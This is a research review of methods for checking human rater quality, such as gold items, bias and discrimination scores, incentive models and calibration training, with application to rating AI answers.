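Adding control items improves the estimate of each worker's bias, but it leaves fewer workers for each ordinary item. The best number of control items is close to the square root of the number of items each worker answers. For a worker who answers 100 items, the exact solution is 9. Using 5 or 20 raises the error by less than 10%, while using 1 or 50 raises it by about two thirds. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the best number rises to about 15.

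An organiser needs fewer control items if they estimate the workers' biases and the true values together, because the workers' agreement on ordinary items then provides further evidence. The best number falls to roughly ℓ/√N, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and N is the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per worker and 2,500 ordinary items, that is 2 control items.

This saving depends on having the right statistical model. In a simulation, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler gave workers personal biases but analysed the answers with a model that assumed none. The joint method then needed almost half of all items to be control items, and still did worse than scoring workers on the control items first. In their real data, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low. Checking the guesses against known prices revealed this shared bias, which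 comparing the students with one another couldn't have done.

The same weakness appears in yes-or-no tasks. Joglekar and colleagues estimate error rates without gold items from how often raters agree. Two raters with error rates p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). With three raters, there are three such equations, which can be solved for all three error rates if the raters make their mistakes independently. If instead all three raters get the same 10% of items wrong, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest, each is wrong on 19% of items and any two agree on 83.8%. The equations then give an error rate of only 8.9%, because they count the shared mistakes as correct answers.

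Disagreement among workers is also a weak guide to which items are hard. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) studied crowd workers who marked details in biomedical texts, and measured a sentence's difficulty by how far their answers differed from a reference. In the training data, where the reference came from a predictive model, the correlation between difficulty and agreement among workers was only 0.30 to 0.34.

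Nine or ten control items may be enough when the goal is to combine many people's answers, as it was for Liu, Steyvers and Ihler. Misjudging one worker's bias then does little damage, because the other workers' answers dilute the error. That doesn't happen when the decision is about one person, and a rater who gets 8 of 9 control items right has a 95% Wilson interval for true accuracy of 57% to 98%.

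### What a single percentage hides

Gold accuracy combines two errors that can have different consequences, rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. If raters judge single answers as right or wrong, and the gold set has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the two raters below both have a gold accuracy of 90%.

| | 90 right answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who accepts everything | Accepts 90, rejects 0 | Accepts 10, rejects 0 |
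| Rater who checks each answer | Accepts 81, rejects 9 | Accepts 1, rejects 9 |

Their false positive rates are 100% and 10%. The rater who checks has a discrimination score, d′, of about 2.6. A rater who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however high her gold accuracy. (A rate of exactly 100% has no finite z, so analysts adjust such scores slightly before calculating.)

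The measure of response bias is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2, where H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers that the rater accepts. It is 0 for a rater with no bias, negative for one who leans towards accepting, and positive for one who leans towards rejecting. The rater who checks has a c of 0. For the rater in the earlier example whose training made her more suspicious, c rose from −0.51 to 0.26 while d′ barely changed.

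In workshop slides, Ipeirotis (2011) described a real worker who sorted websites into categories that included G and X, and marked almost all of them G. The worker was right on an estimated 99.9% of the G sites and 0.8% of the X sites. If 90% of the sites were G and the rest X, the worker would have scored 90% overall. Ipeirotis warned that the overall error rate isn't enough to identify a spammer. Joglekar and colleagues likewise estimate the two error rates separately, whereas their earlier method assumed they were equal.

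A balanced gold set, with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, would give the first rater in the table 50% and leave the second at 90%. It would also measure the second rater's false positive rate more precisely. Accepting 1 of 10 wrong answers gives a Wilson interval from 2% to 40%, which covers both an excellent rater and one who is easily fooled, while accepting 5 of 50 narrows the interval to between 4% and 21%. A gold set of 100 items may therefore estimate accuracy fairly well but contain too few wrong answers to show whether a rater is easily fooled.

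Preference raters usually choose between two answers, so they can't accept everything, but other habits can still earn them a good score. If the longer answer is the better one in 85 of 100 gold pairs, a rater who always picks the longer answer scores 85%. To detect this, the organiser has to score the other 15 pairs separately. Similarly, to detect a preference for fluency or neat step-by-step reasoning, the organiser has to separately score the pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong.

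### Raters who aim for the pass mark

The calculations above treat a rater's accuracy as fixed. Raters who know that they are being tested may change how hard they work, and Liu and colleagues, the 2025 team who proposed selecting gold items with a reward model, analysed what happens when they do. They used a principal-agent model, the economist's standard description of an employer who can't observe how hard an employee works. The company moves first and the rater responds:

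1. The company announces a base payment and a bonus, which the rater gets if her estimated effort on n gold items clears a threshold τ.
2. The rater chooses her effort θ, which the company can't see. More effort costs her more, and each further increase costs at least as much as the one before. She picks the level at which the value of her expected pay, minus the cost of her effort, is highest.
3. The company estimates θ from her answers to the gold items and pays her accordingly.

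If the rater kept her effort at a fixed level above the threshold, her chance of failing by accident would fall exponentially with the number of gold items, n.

A strategic rater, however, takes advantage of the more reliable test. When luck matters less, she needs a smaller margin above the threshold to be fairly sure of the bonus, so she can save effort by cutting the margin. Liu and colleagues work this out for a case in which each gold item yields a score with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The benefit of a little more effort is then the bonus B multiplied by the rate at which effort raises her chance of passing:

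B × √(n/2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

She increases her effort until this benefit just covers the cost. Her margin, θ − τ, then shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). The standard error of the company's estimate shrinks as 1/√n, so her margin measured in standard errors grows very slowly, as √(log n). Her chance of failing therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

The theorem gives this rate for the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which nearly equals the chance of failing when that chance is small. Liu and colleagues also show that the rate can't be improved in general. They construct a case in which no pass-or-fail contract that gets the desired effort from the rater does better.

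The table below applies the formula to an invented case. The cost of effort rises at a constant rate, and the bonus equals the cost of going from no effort (0) to full effort (1).

| Gold items | Margin of the strategic rater | Chance that she fails | Chance if she had kept the margin at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | 0.0001% |

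The pass mark therefore matters more than the length of the test. If a company sets the mark low to weed out only the worst raters, strategic raters who could do better will lower their effort towards it. Adding gold items brings them closer to the mark, so the company has to raise the mark as it adds items to keep effort at the level it wants.

Liu and colleagues also consider paying in proportion to the average gold score. The gap between the company's result and the one it would get if it could see effort directly then shrinks at a rate of 1/n, which is faster than with a bonus. They don't clearly prefer this scheme, because it gives the company less control over how much effort raters choose to make.

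Fining workers for each detected error also avoids a threshold. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) describes a worker who can lower her error probability e at an effort cost f(e). If a supervisor checks her with probability p and fines her C for an error, she minimises f(e) + pCe. Her effort depends on the product pC, so if the supervisor checks half as often, the fine must double to keep her effort the same.

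With a fixed fine, the supervisor's work grows in proportion to the number of workers. To avoid this, De Alfaro and colleagues arrange workers in a hierarchy in which each one shares a task with every worker directly below and checks their answers, so the supervisor checks only the workers at the top. They prove that the incentive holds even if the supervisor occasionally makes mistakes. But a persuasive wrong answer might fool checkers at every level, who would then fine the workers who saw through it.

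These models assume that raters know the terms and calculate precisely. In practice, raters may not know how many gold items they will see or what the pass mark is, and many probably work carefully out of habit or pride. Experiments are needed to measure how much raters actually lower their effort.

### Whether raters behave alike on gold and ordinary items

Using a gold score to judge a rater's other work assumes that she behaves the same way on gold items and ordinary ones. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a single effort level θ produces her answers to both. From this assumption they derive two criteria for choosing gold items.

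Gold items need answers that are not in doubt. If two responses are equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50% chance of choosing either one at any level of effort, so the rater's choice carries no information about θ. Differences in taste would also affect the score, regardless of the raters' effort.

Gold items also need the same format as ordinary items, because a rater who recognises them can put less effort into the rest. De Alfaro and colleagues raise the same objection to gold items in peer-graded homework.

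Using pairs with near-certain answers has a drawback even if raters differ only in effort. When the better answer leads by 9 points, the formula gives a rater at half effort a 98.9% chance of choosing correctly and a rater at full effort a 99.99% chance. No practical number of such pairs could tell the two raters apart. With a 2-point lead, the chances are 73% and 88%, and the difference would show up within a few dozen items. Liu and colleagues pick the pairs about which a reward model is most certain, which gives a test that can identify raters who click almost at random but hardly distinguishes between the rest.

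The larger problem is that choosing gold items for certainty tends to remove the items that mislead people. Giving the gold items the same format as the rest of the queue doesn't bring those items back. *Millionaire* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a paper on paying workers who can ask for hints, assumes that gold questions sit at random positions among the others, and describes this as a standard assumption in the analysis of payment schemes. Random positions keep workers from guessing where the checks are, but they don't bring back the misleading items either, because they don't make the gold questions a random sample of the queue.

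A confidence interval can't correct for this, because it accounts only for chance in which items came up, not for how the organiser chose them. The interval of 83% to 94% for 90 correct out of 100 describes the rater's accuracy on items like those in the gold set. Klie and colleagues similarly consider software that searches for annotation errors less suitable for estimating quality, because the items it picks may not be representative. They recommend having experts check a random sample of the finished work. Such a sample includes persuasive items about as often as they occur in the work, though the experts may also be misled by some of them.

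Liu and colleagues' test of their gold items couldn't reveal the gap, because the ordinary items were also clear, though less so. They kept only ordinary pairs for which a reward model put the probability of the recorded choice above 90%. For the gold items, that probability was above 99.99%.

The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the size of the gap. In a queue, 90% of the items are of ordinary difficulty and 10% contain persuasive wrong answers, which raters judge correctly 35% of the time. The gold set contains only ordinary items. Before feedback, raters are right on 90% of ordinary items, so their total accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 35% = 84.5%. Feedback raises their gold accuracy to 95%. If nothing changes on the persuasive items, total accuracy rises to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 35% = 89%.

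The improvement is real, and the organiser would be right to welcome it. It also leaves raters exactly as easy to fool as before. Persuasive items made up 42% of their mistakes before the feedback and make up 59% afterwards. Even a perfect gold score would leave total accuracy at 93.5%. The gold score also looks the same if feedback changes how raters respond to persuasion, in either direction:

| Assumed case | Gold accuracy | Acceptance of persuasive wrong answers | Total accuracy |
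|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 90% | 65% | 84.5% |
| After, with no effect on persuasion | 95% | 65% | 89% |
| After, with raters easier to persuade | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| After, with raters harder to persuade | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

Gold accuracy and total accuracy both rise after feedback in all three cases. So even an organiser who could measure total accuracy would see an improvement in the case where raters had become easier to fool.

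The gain on ordinary items matters less when several raters judge each item. Suppose five raters judge each item independently and the majority decides. The majority is already right on 99.1% of ordinary items before feedback, and feedback raises this to 99.9%. But the majority accepts persuasive wrong answers 76% of the time, more often than a single rater does. If feedback doesn't change how often raters accept those answers, total accuracy rises only from 91.6% to 92.2%.

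Feedback, like extra effort, could lead raters to redo the sums or only to follow the argument more closely. Either habit could raise their gold accuracy by the same amount, so the organiser can't tell which one they have picked up without testing them on persuasive items with known answers.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 65% to 50%, such a test needs about 170 judgments of persuasive wrong answers from raters who got feedback and another 170 from raters who didn't. If persuasive items made up 10% of the gold set, as they do in the imaginary queue, each group would have to judge about 1,700 gold items. Both numbers assume that the judgments are independent, and they would be higher if the same few raters judged the same few items repeatedly.

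## Experiments on gold checks and feedback with crowd workers

Liu and colleagues followed their theorem about strategic raters with an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They asked 90 raters to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold items. For 45 raters, the gold items were realistic ones, the two pairs about which a reward model was most certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line naming the answer to select, which made them instructed checks. They told all the raters that the task contained a check that looked like the other items, and that passing it would earn a bonus worth half the base pay. They then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

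| Type of gold item | Raters who passed both | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

This comparison measures the effect of selecting raters. Raters who missed a realistic gold item were less accurate elsewhere, so an organiser could improve the data by dropping them. If a third of the raters failed, for example, dropping them would raise accuracy on the seven pairs from 88.5% to 92.2%. The organiser would also lose a third of the workforce, and most of those raters were clearly not clicking at random.

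The experiment can't show that gold items made anyone more careful. Liu and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that realistic gold items influence raters' behaviour more strongly. But a gap would appear even if the gold items influenced nobody, as long as careful raters do better on everything. Testing whether gold items deter careless work would require a third group with no gold items and no bonus tied to them.

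It is also uncertain whether realistic gold selects raters better than instructed checks do. The two gaps differ by 4 points, but with 45 raters judging seven pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference is at least about 5 points. In the instructed checks, as Liu and colleagues print them, the added line is inside the user's message, and in one pair it names the answer that explains how to turn an ex's friends against them. A rater who followed the general instruction to choose the safer answer would have failed that check. Some raters who failed may therefore have been attentive, which would narrow the gap for instructed checks.

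None of this is direct evidence about persuasion, because the seven ordinary pairs also had clear answers. Raters who got them wrong were probably hurrying, misreading, or applying a different idea of safety.

### How the mix of gold answers shifts later judgments

Le and colleagues studied what workers learn from gold items in an experiment on search results for an online shop. They recruited 255 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and split them at random among five groups. The groups had the same instructions, feedback on missed items and rule for blocking inaccurate workers, but differed in the mix of right answers among their training items. The right answer was "Not Matching" for 8% of the training items in one group and 84% in another. It was also the right answer for about 83% of the results that the workers then judged.

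| "Not Matching" share of training items | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on "Not Matching" results | Accuracy on other results (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 62% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 63% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 59% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 61% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. Workers who had seen more "Not Matching" items in training got more of those results right but were no more accurate on the other results, so the whole gain in overall accuracy came from the common label. Some of this gain must be response bias, since workers learn how often to expect a label and lean towards it. Bias alone would have lowered accuracy on the other results by more, so workers probably also got better at recognising "Not Matching" results. Even so, the average worker in every group scored below the 83% that someone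 would get by labelling every result "Not Matching".

Le and colleagues recommend a balanced mix of training items. When they took the majority vote of the workers who judged each result, the group with 47% "Not Matching" items did best, at 87.7%. The group with 84%, whose training mix was closest to the real one, reached 85%. But they ran each mix only once, and the groups differed in which workers remained after training. In the balanced group, 2 of 27 workers failed training, compared with 13 of 50 in the group with 56%.

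Every group got gold items and feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback helps, but it does show that feedback can teach a habit the organiser never intended. Similarly, a gold set in which the more polished answer is nearly always right could teach raters to trust polish. Their accuracy would rise on gold items and most ordinary items, but fall on pairs in which the polished answer is wrong.

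### Visible gold compared with no gold

The visible-gold study by Hettiachchi and colleagues included a group without gold items. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in photographs that contained between 1 and 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, and gave 0 for each missed face. After a visible gold photograph, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, the number of faces they had missed, and their score.

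The researchers also tried other common ways of improving quality, including two that changed how they paid the workers.

| Condition | Mean overlap score |
|---|---|
| Standard pay, no gold | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay, with a bonus for each face marked correctly | 59.5 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible gold throughout, one for every four ordinary photographs | 75.5 |
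| The same, with a bonus for accuracy instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Visible gold often at first, then rarely | 75.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

The basic forms of visible gold added about 2 points, and no other method in the study beat standard pay. Each condition used a separate group of workers, and the standard-pay group had only 24, some of whom worked on far more photographs than others. A 2-point difference could therefore be partly due to who happened to take part.

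Part of the gain probably came from selection. In the basic forms, the researchers blocked nobody and only warned workers that they might lose access to future tasks. Many workers still left after a few photographs, which Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome as a sign that some people quit when they meet quality checks. All the workers came from a pool that had already qualified for this kind of task, so the weakest had presumably been screened out before the study began.

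In the improved version, workers saw their running accuracy and quality tier in a banner at the top of the screen, and could earn bonuses for staying in the higher tiers. Anyone who failed a gold photograph got another one straight away. Workers who failed three in a row and had an average below the minimum lost access. The score of 79.3 therefore reflects a mix of learning, deterrence and selection, and the study can't separate their effects.

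Hettiachchi and colleagues found that most of the extra gain came on photographs with the most faces, and suggest that the running score encouraged workers to take more care over them. A worker who misses a face in a crowd usually hasn't looked hard enough and can fix the mistake by looking again. This result may not carry over to persuasive wrong answers, because a rater can reread one carefully and still believe it.

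Incentives had mixed effects. The two pay schemes tied to the number of faces lowered quality, perhaps because workers doubted that a low-paying task would deliver its bonus. Offering a bonus for good gold scores worked no better than threatening to exclude people for bad ones. The scores were 74.7 and 75.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their review of earlier work, Hettiachchi and colleagues report that several early studies, which used fairly easy tasks, found no effect of pay on quality. Ho and colleagues and Ye and colleagues later found an effect in tasks where more time or effort improves the work. Yin and Chen found that moderately engaged workers responded to pay, while very engaged and very disengaged workers hardly did.

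If rating AI answers is like this, a bonus tied to gold scores would mostly affect the raters in the middle. It would also reward them only for doing well on the kinds of error in the gold set.

### Feedback from a checklist

Organisers can also give feedback on open-ended work, which has no known answer. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, compared 105 workers on Mechanical Turk who each wrote reviews of six products they owned. The workers fell into three groups:

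- One group wrote the six reviews without any feedback.
- Another group assessed each of their own reviews against a checklist of ten features of a good review, such as personal stories and comparisons with other products.
- In the third group, an expert filled in the same checklist, gave a rating from 1 to 9 and could add comments, all while the worker wrote the next review.

Self-assessment and expert feedback both led to better reviews than no feedback, and workers in both groups improved from one review to the next. The expert rated every review without knowing which group it came from and before the worker could revise it, so the improvement wasn't just the result of revision. Dow and colleagues found no overall difference in quality between the two groups, though workers who received expert feedback revised more.

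This is evidence of learning, because every worker who finished earned the same $1.50 whatever the quality and so had no financial reason to write better reviews. The researchers also assigned workers to the three groups in rotation, not by how well they wrote. The expert's assessments took about 60 hours over seven days, whereas self-assessment took only the workers' time.

Workers who marked their own work learned about as much as those who heard from an expert, so they most likely learned what the organisers were looking for. The instructions had already covered the main points of the checklist, but going through it after each review made workers apply those points. In rating operations this would count as norming, which helps raters who are careful but don't know the standard.

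A checklist protects much less against a persuasive wrong answer. A rater who asks herself "Did I check the reasoning?" after choosing the tidy answer about the train may sincerely tick the box, because she did follow the steps. An expert who knew that 85 minutes isn't an hour and a quarter could correct her.

### Worked examples, practice and reviewing other people's work

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared showing people the right answer after they try a question with several other ways of teaching them. The task was to answer difficult questions by searching the web, which usually meant finding several facts and combining them. Workers on Mechanical Turk trained on two questions and then answered up to five new ones without feedback. The researchers assigned 1,872 workers to five groups in rotation.

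| Training | Correct on the new questions | Workers who finished everything | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Answering two questions, without feedback | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Answering two gold questions, then seeing the answer and an expert's solution | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two solutions by other workers | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

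Of the four kinds of training, reading expert solutions produced the best results and cost the least. Workers who answered gold questions and then saw the same solutions did only 3 points better than workers with no training, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Dropout makes the gold result look even weaker. Only 26% of the workers who started in the gold group answered any new questions, compared with 53% in the group without training. Those who stayed through an hour of hard questions were probably more committed than average, which should have raised the gold group's score.

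Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who had just answered a question read the solution only to find what they got wrong, as students often do with a marked exercise, while workers who had only the solution to go on had to read how the expert worked. This fits the worked example effect from education research, in which beginners learn more from studying solved problems than from solving problems themselves.

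The expert solutions may also have worked by raising effort. The group that read them spent 9.6 minutes on each new question, against 8.3 minutes for untrained workers and 6.7 minutes for the gold group. Workers in the expert-solution group rated their training 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the task and 3.3 for improving their general search skills. So they learned from the examples, in part, how thorough the organisers wanted them to be.

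Checking other workers' solutions is the training closest to preference rating, since the worker reads and judges somebody else's answer and reasoning. It raised accuracy to 55%, a statistically significant gain in a question-by-question comparison. Doroudi and colleagues found that checking longer solutions tended to go with better performance afterwards (a correlation of 0.46), while whether the solution was right made no clear difference.

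In a second experiment with 954 workers, the researchers had one group check a short solution and then a long one. That group got 59% of the new questions right, the same as workers who read expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 workers who had checked two fairly long solutions reached 69%, but the researchers picked out this subgroup after collecting the data, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

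These experiments measured whether checking solutions made people better at finding answers, not whether it made them better at spotting wrong ones, which is what a preference rater does. Someone might pick up good search strategies from a long, well-organised solution and still believe its wrong conclusion.

### After the feedback stops, and on new kinds of item

If feedback teaches a lasting skill, its effect should continue after the feedback stops. The visible-gold study is a rough test of this because one group saw gold photographs only at the start. That group's work got worse over time, as did the work of people who saw no gold, while quality held steady among workers who kept seeing gold photographs. Continued checks seem to have kept people attentive, which the early gold photographs alone did not do. This evidence is imperfect because the workers who did many photographs chose to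 stay and may have differed between groups.

There is little evidence over longer periods. Dow and colleagues did not measure long-term learning, and the workers in Doroudi and colleagues' experiments answered the new questions in the same sitting as their training. Doroudi and colleagues do mention a study by Moraveji and colleagues in which search tips made people more efficient, and the gain was still there on similar tasks a week later, but those tips were written for particular tasks.

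The new items in most of these studies closely resembled the old ones. Le and colleagues' workers kept judging search results for the same shop, and the product reviews all had to satisfy the same checklist. Doroudi and colleagues, however, used new questions that differed enough from the training questions, and from one another, that workers couldn't just repeat a search that had worked before. The results for individual questions show what workers did and didn't learn from the gold training.

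Most of the questions required workers to find one fact in order to look up another, and many workers gave the first fact as their answer. For example, one training question required first finding the title of a Borges short story, and workers often submitted that title. This mistake was possible on four of the five new questions, and workers with gold training made it less often than any other group. On question A, it accounted for 31% of their wrong answers, compared with 61% for untrained workers. They also got question A right more often, 84% of the time compared with 67%.

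Question B, which had no such trap, asked for the name of a freeway, and workers could come across many plausible names along the way. The gold group did worst, with 26% answering correctly, compared with 43% of the untrained group. The gap may be partly due to chance, because the gold group gave at most 95 answers and this is one of many comparisons.

Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who got the training questions right may have taken this as a sign that they were doing well enough, put in less effort afterwards, and accepted the first reasonable name without checking it. If so, outcome feedback helped workers avoid one kind of mistake but made them quicker to accept a plausible wrong answer of another kind. The same could happen to preference raters who keep hearing that they passed their gold items. Researchers could test this explanation by telling some workers only about their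 mistakes and others about their successes as well, then giving both groups questions with an unfamiliar trap.

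## Experiments on calibration training for probability judgments

Doroudi and colleagues suggested that workers who passed their gold questions became overconfident. If so, an organiser could try telling workers how often they are wrong when they feel sure. A rater who learned that she was right on only 75% of the judgments she made with 90% confidence might recheck those judgments or pass some to a colleague. Psychologists have tested this kind of training since the 1950s, using trivia questions, sports forecasts and pictures.

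### How to score confidence

Suppose a rater reads ten AI answers and states the probability that each one is right. In fact five are right and five are wrong. A calibration table groups the answers by the probability she gave:

| Stated probability that the answer is right | Answers | Right | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
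| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.84 |

The last column leads to the Brier score, which Brier published in a weather journal in 1950:

Brier score = average of (f − d)²

Here f is the stated probability, and d is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer she gave 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Her ten squared errors sum to 2.18, so her Brier score is 0.218. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

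The score alone doesn't reveal why someone did well or badly. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use a standard way of splitting it into parts:

Brier score = variability + calibration index − discrimination index

- Variability depends only on the mix of right and wrong answers, which the rater can't control. With half of the answers right, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
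- The calibration index is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share right in each row, averaged over the ten answers. Here it is (4 × 0.15² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.15²)/10 = 0.018. Lower is better.
- The discrimination index is the squared gap between each row's share right and the overall share right, averaged in the same way. Here it is (4 × 0.25² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.25²)/10 = 0.05. Higher is better. It measures much the same ability as d′, but from stated probabilities.

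Suppose the rater studies this table, then rates ten similar answers, saying 75% where she would have said 90% and 25% where she would have said 10%. Her calibration index falls to 0 and her Brier score improves to 0.200. Her discrimination index is still 0.05 because she has sorted the answers into the same groups and changed only the numbers attached to them. She still leans towards accepting a wrong answer in the top row and rejecting a right one in the bottom row.

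If she had learned to recognise errors instead, all four answers in her top row might be right and all four in the bottom row wrong. Her discrimination index would then be 0.2 and her Brier score 0.058, even if she still said 90% and 10%.

Many studies also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct judgments. The rater was 90% confident in eight of her ten judgments, and six of those eight were correct. Counting her two 50% judgments as half right, she was 82% confident on average and 70% correct, so her overconfidence was 12 points.

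The wording of the question affects these scores. If a well-calibrated rater always gives either a 75% or a 25% chance that answer A is better, her numbers usefully separate the pairs where A is probably better from those where B is. If the organiser instead asks how sure she is of her choice, she says 75% every time and her discrimination index is 0. Stone and Opel therefore asked for the probability of a fixed event, which for preference work would be that answer A is better.

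### Feedback on a person's own calibration

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports what was probably the most intensive of the early experiments. Participants answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and stating the probability that their choice was correct. After each session they received their Brier score, their overconfidence and a graph of their calibration, and spent 5 to 10 minutes discussing the results with a researcher. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session experiment gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

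A rating operation could easily run one such session, although it would need 200 gold items per rater. But according to Stone and Opel's review, the feedback didn't improve discrimination. A calibration graph can show a rater that a quarter of her 90% judgments were wrong, but not which ones or what they had in common.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared four kinds of feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts of football game results in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three.

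| Feedback | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened in each game | Very little |
| Calibration | How often the event happened at each stated probability | Better calibration, and fewer probabilities that were too high |
| Resolution (another word for discrimination) | How well the forecasts separated games in which the event happened from the others | Much the same as outcome feedback |
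| Covariance | How closely the forecasts rose and fell with the results | Much the same as outcome feedback |

The gain from calibration feedback came in one step, between the second and third sessions. Forecasters who got any of the three kinds of performance feedback also switched from finely graded probabilities such as 0.72 to round ones such as 0.7, and those who got calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different numbers as well. They seem to have learned more about using the probability scale than about football. Resolution feedback showed them how well they separated the two kinds of game, but not how to separate them better.

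Outcome feedback, which organisers can give on gold items, had almost no effect here. But a football result comes with no explanation, whereas the workers in Le and colleagues' shopping study read a reason with each correct answer, which could have taught them something about the next item.

Stone and Opel know of one contrary result, from Sharp and colleagues (1988), who found that personal performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Participants had to come up with their own answers to general knowledge questions. They left more than a third blank, and the researchers excluded the blanks from the analysis. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback led people to use more of the probability scale, which raises the discrimination score even when nobody has learned anything.

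### Feedback on the subject matter

Stone and Opel then tested whether information about the task improves discrimination, as performance feedback improves calibration. They showed 84 students with no training in art history two sets of 100 slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two given periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. Half of the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, based on how an earlier group of students had done on them.

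Between the two sets, the researchers split the students at random into three groups:

- The performance feedback group received personal calibration graphs from the first set. A researcher spent a few minutes with each student, explaining the graph and advising them not to overuse extreme probabilities.
- The environmental feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 of the slides they had already seen. (Environmental feedback is information about the thing being judged, and says nothing about the person judging it.)
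- The control group did an unrelated task.

| Slides and group | Overconfidence, before → after (points) | Discrimination index, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard, environmental feedback | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard, no feedback | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
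| Easy, performance feedback | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy, environmental feedback | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy, no feedback | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence without changing discrimination, while the lecture improved discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence on the hard slides. The differences from the control group were clearest on the hard slides, where everyone had more room to improve. On the easy slides, the control group's discrimination also improved, so the lecture's advantage there could be due to chance.

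The students who got performance feedback became less overconfident mainly because they stopped answering 0% and 100%. Most of their judgments now fell between 30% and 70%, whereas the other two groups used those two numbers more than any others. They were following the researcher's advice, and on the easy slides they overcorrected slightly, ending up 2 points underconfident.

The lecture increased students' overconfidence on the easy slides from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel think this happened because the lecture described the features of each period in rather absolute terms, so students expected to get nearly everything right afterwards. They compare this with a 1965 experiment in which Oskamp gave psychologists and students more and more information about a man called Joseph Kidd. The participants became much more confident in their answers to questions about him, but hardly more accurate.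 Stone and Opel's students did learn from the lecture, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

A lecture for raters on the usual signs of a bad AI answer could have the same result. A rater who has learned the warning signs may be more accurate overall but also more confident that a wrong answer is right when it shows none of them. Stone and Opel recommend giving people both kinds of feedback, though they didn't test the combination.

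Calibration can also appear to improve when only people's knowledge has changed. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the crossover at about 77% correct. In a 1977 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European handwriting from American. The trained group got 71% right, compared with 51% for the untrained group, and was also better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the task having become easier, not to any skill at judging one's own certainty. An organiser who compares raters' calibration before and after training therefore needs gold sets of several difficulties, or she may mistake an effect of item difficulty for an effect of training.

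### When feedback only makes people less confident

Almost anything that lowers a person's confidence will improve her calibration on a task where she is overconfident. To find out whether she has become a better judge of her own certainty, researchers have to test her on a task where she starts out underconfident. Kelly and Mandel did this by chance in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), when they tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours.

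The course teaches a routine to apply to each judgment:

1. Make an initial estimate.
2. Imagine a choice between winning $1,000 if the judgment is correct and winning $1,000 on a wheel whose odds equal the stated confidence. Someone who prefers the wheel isn't as sure as she said and should lower the number. Someone who prefers to bet on her judgment should raise it.
3. Assume that the judgment is wrong, and think of reasons why it might be.
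4. Apply the corrections that earlier test feedback recommended.

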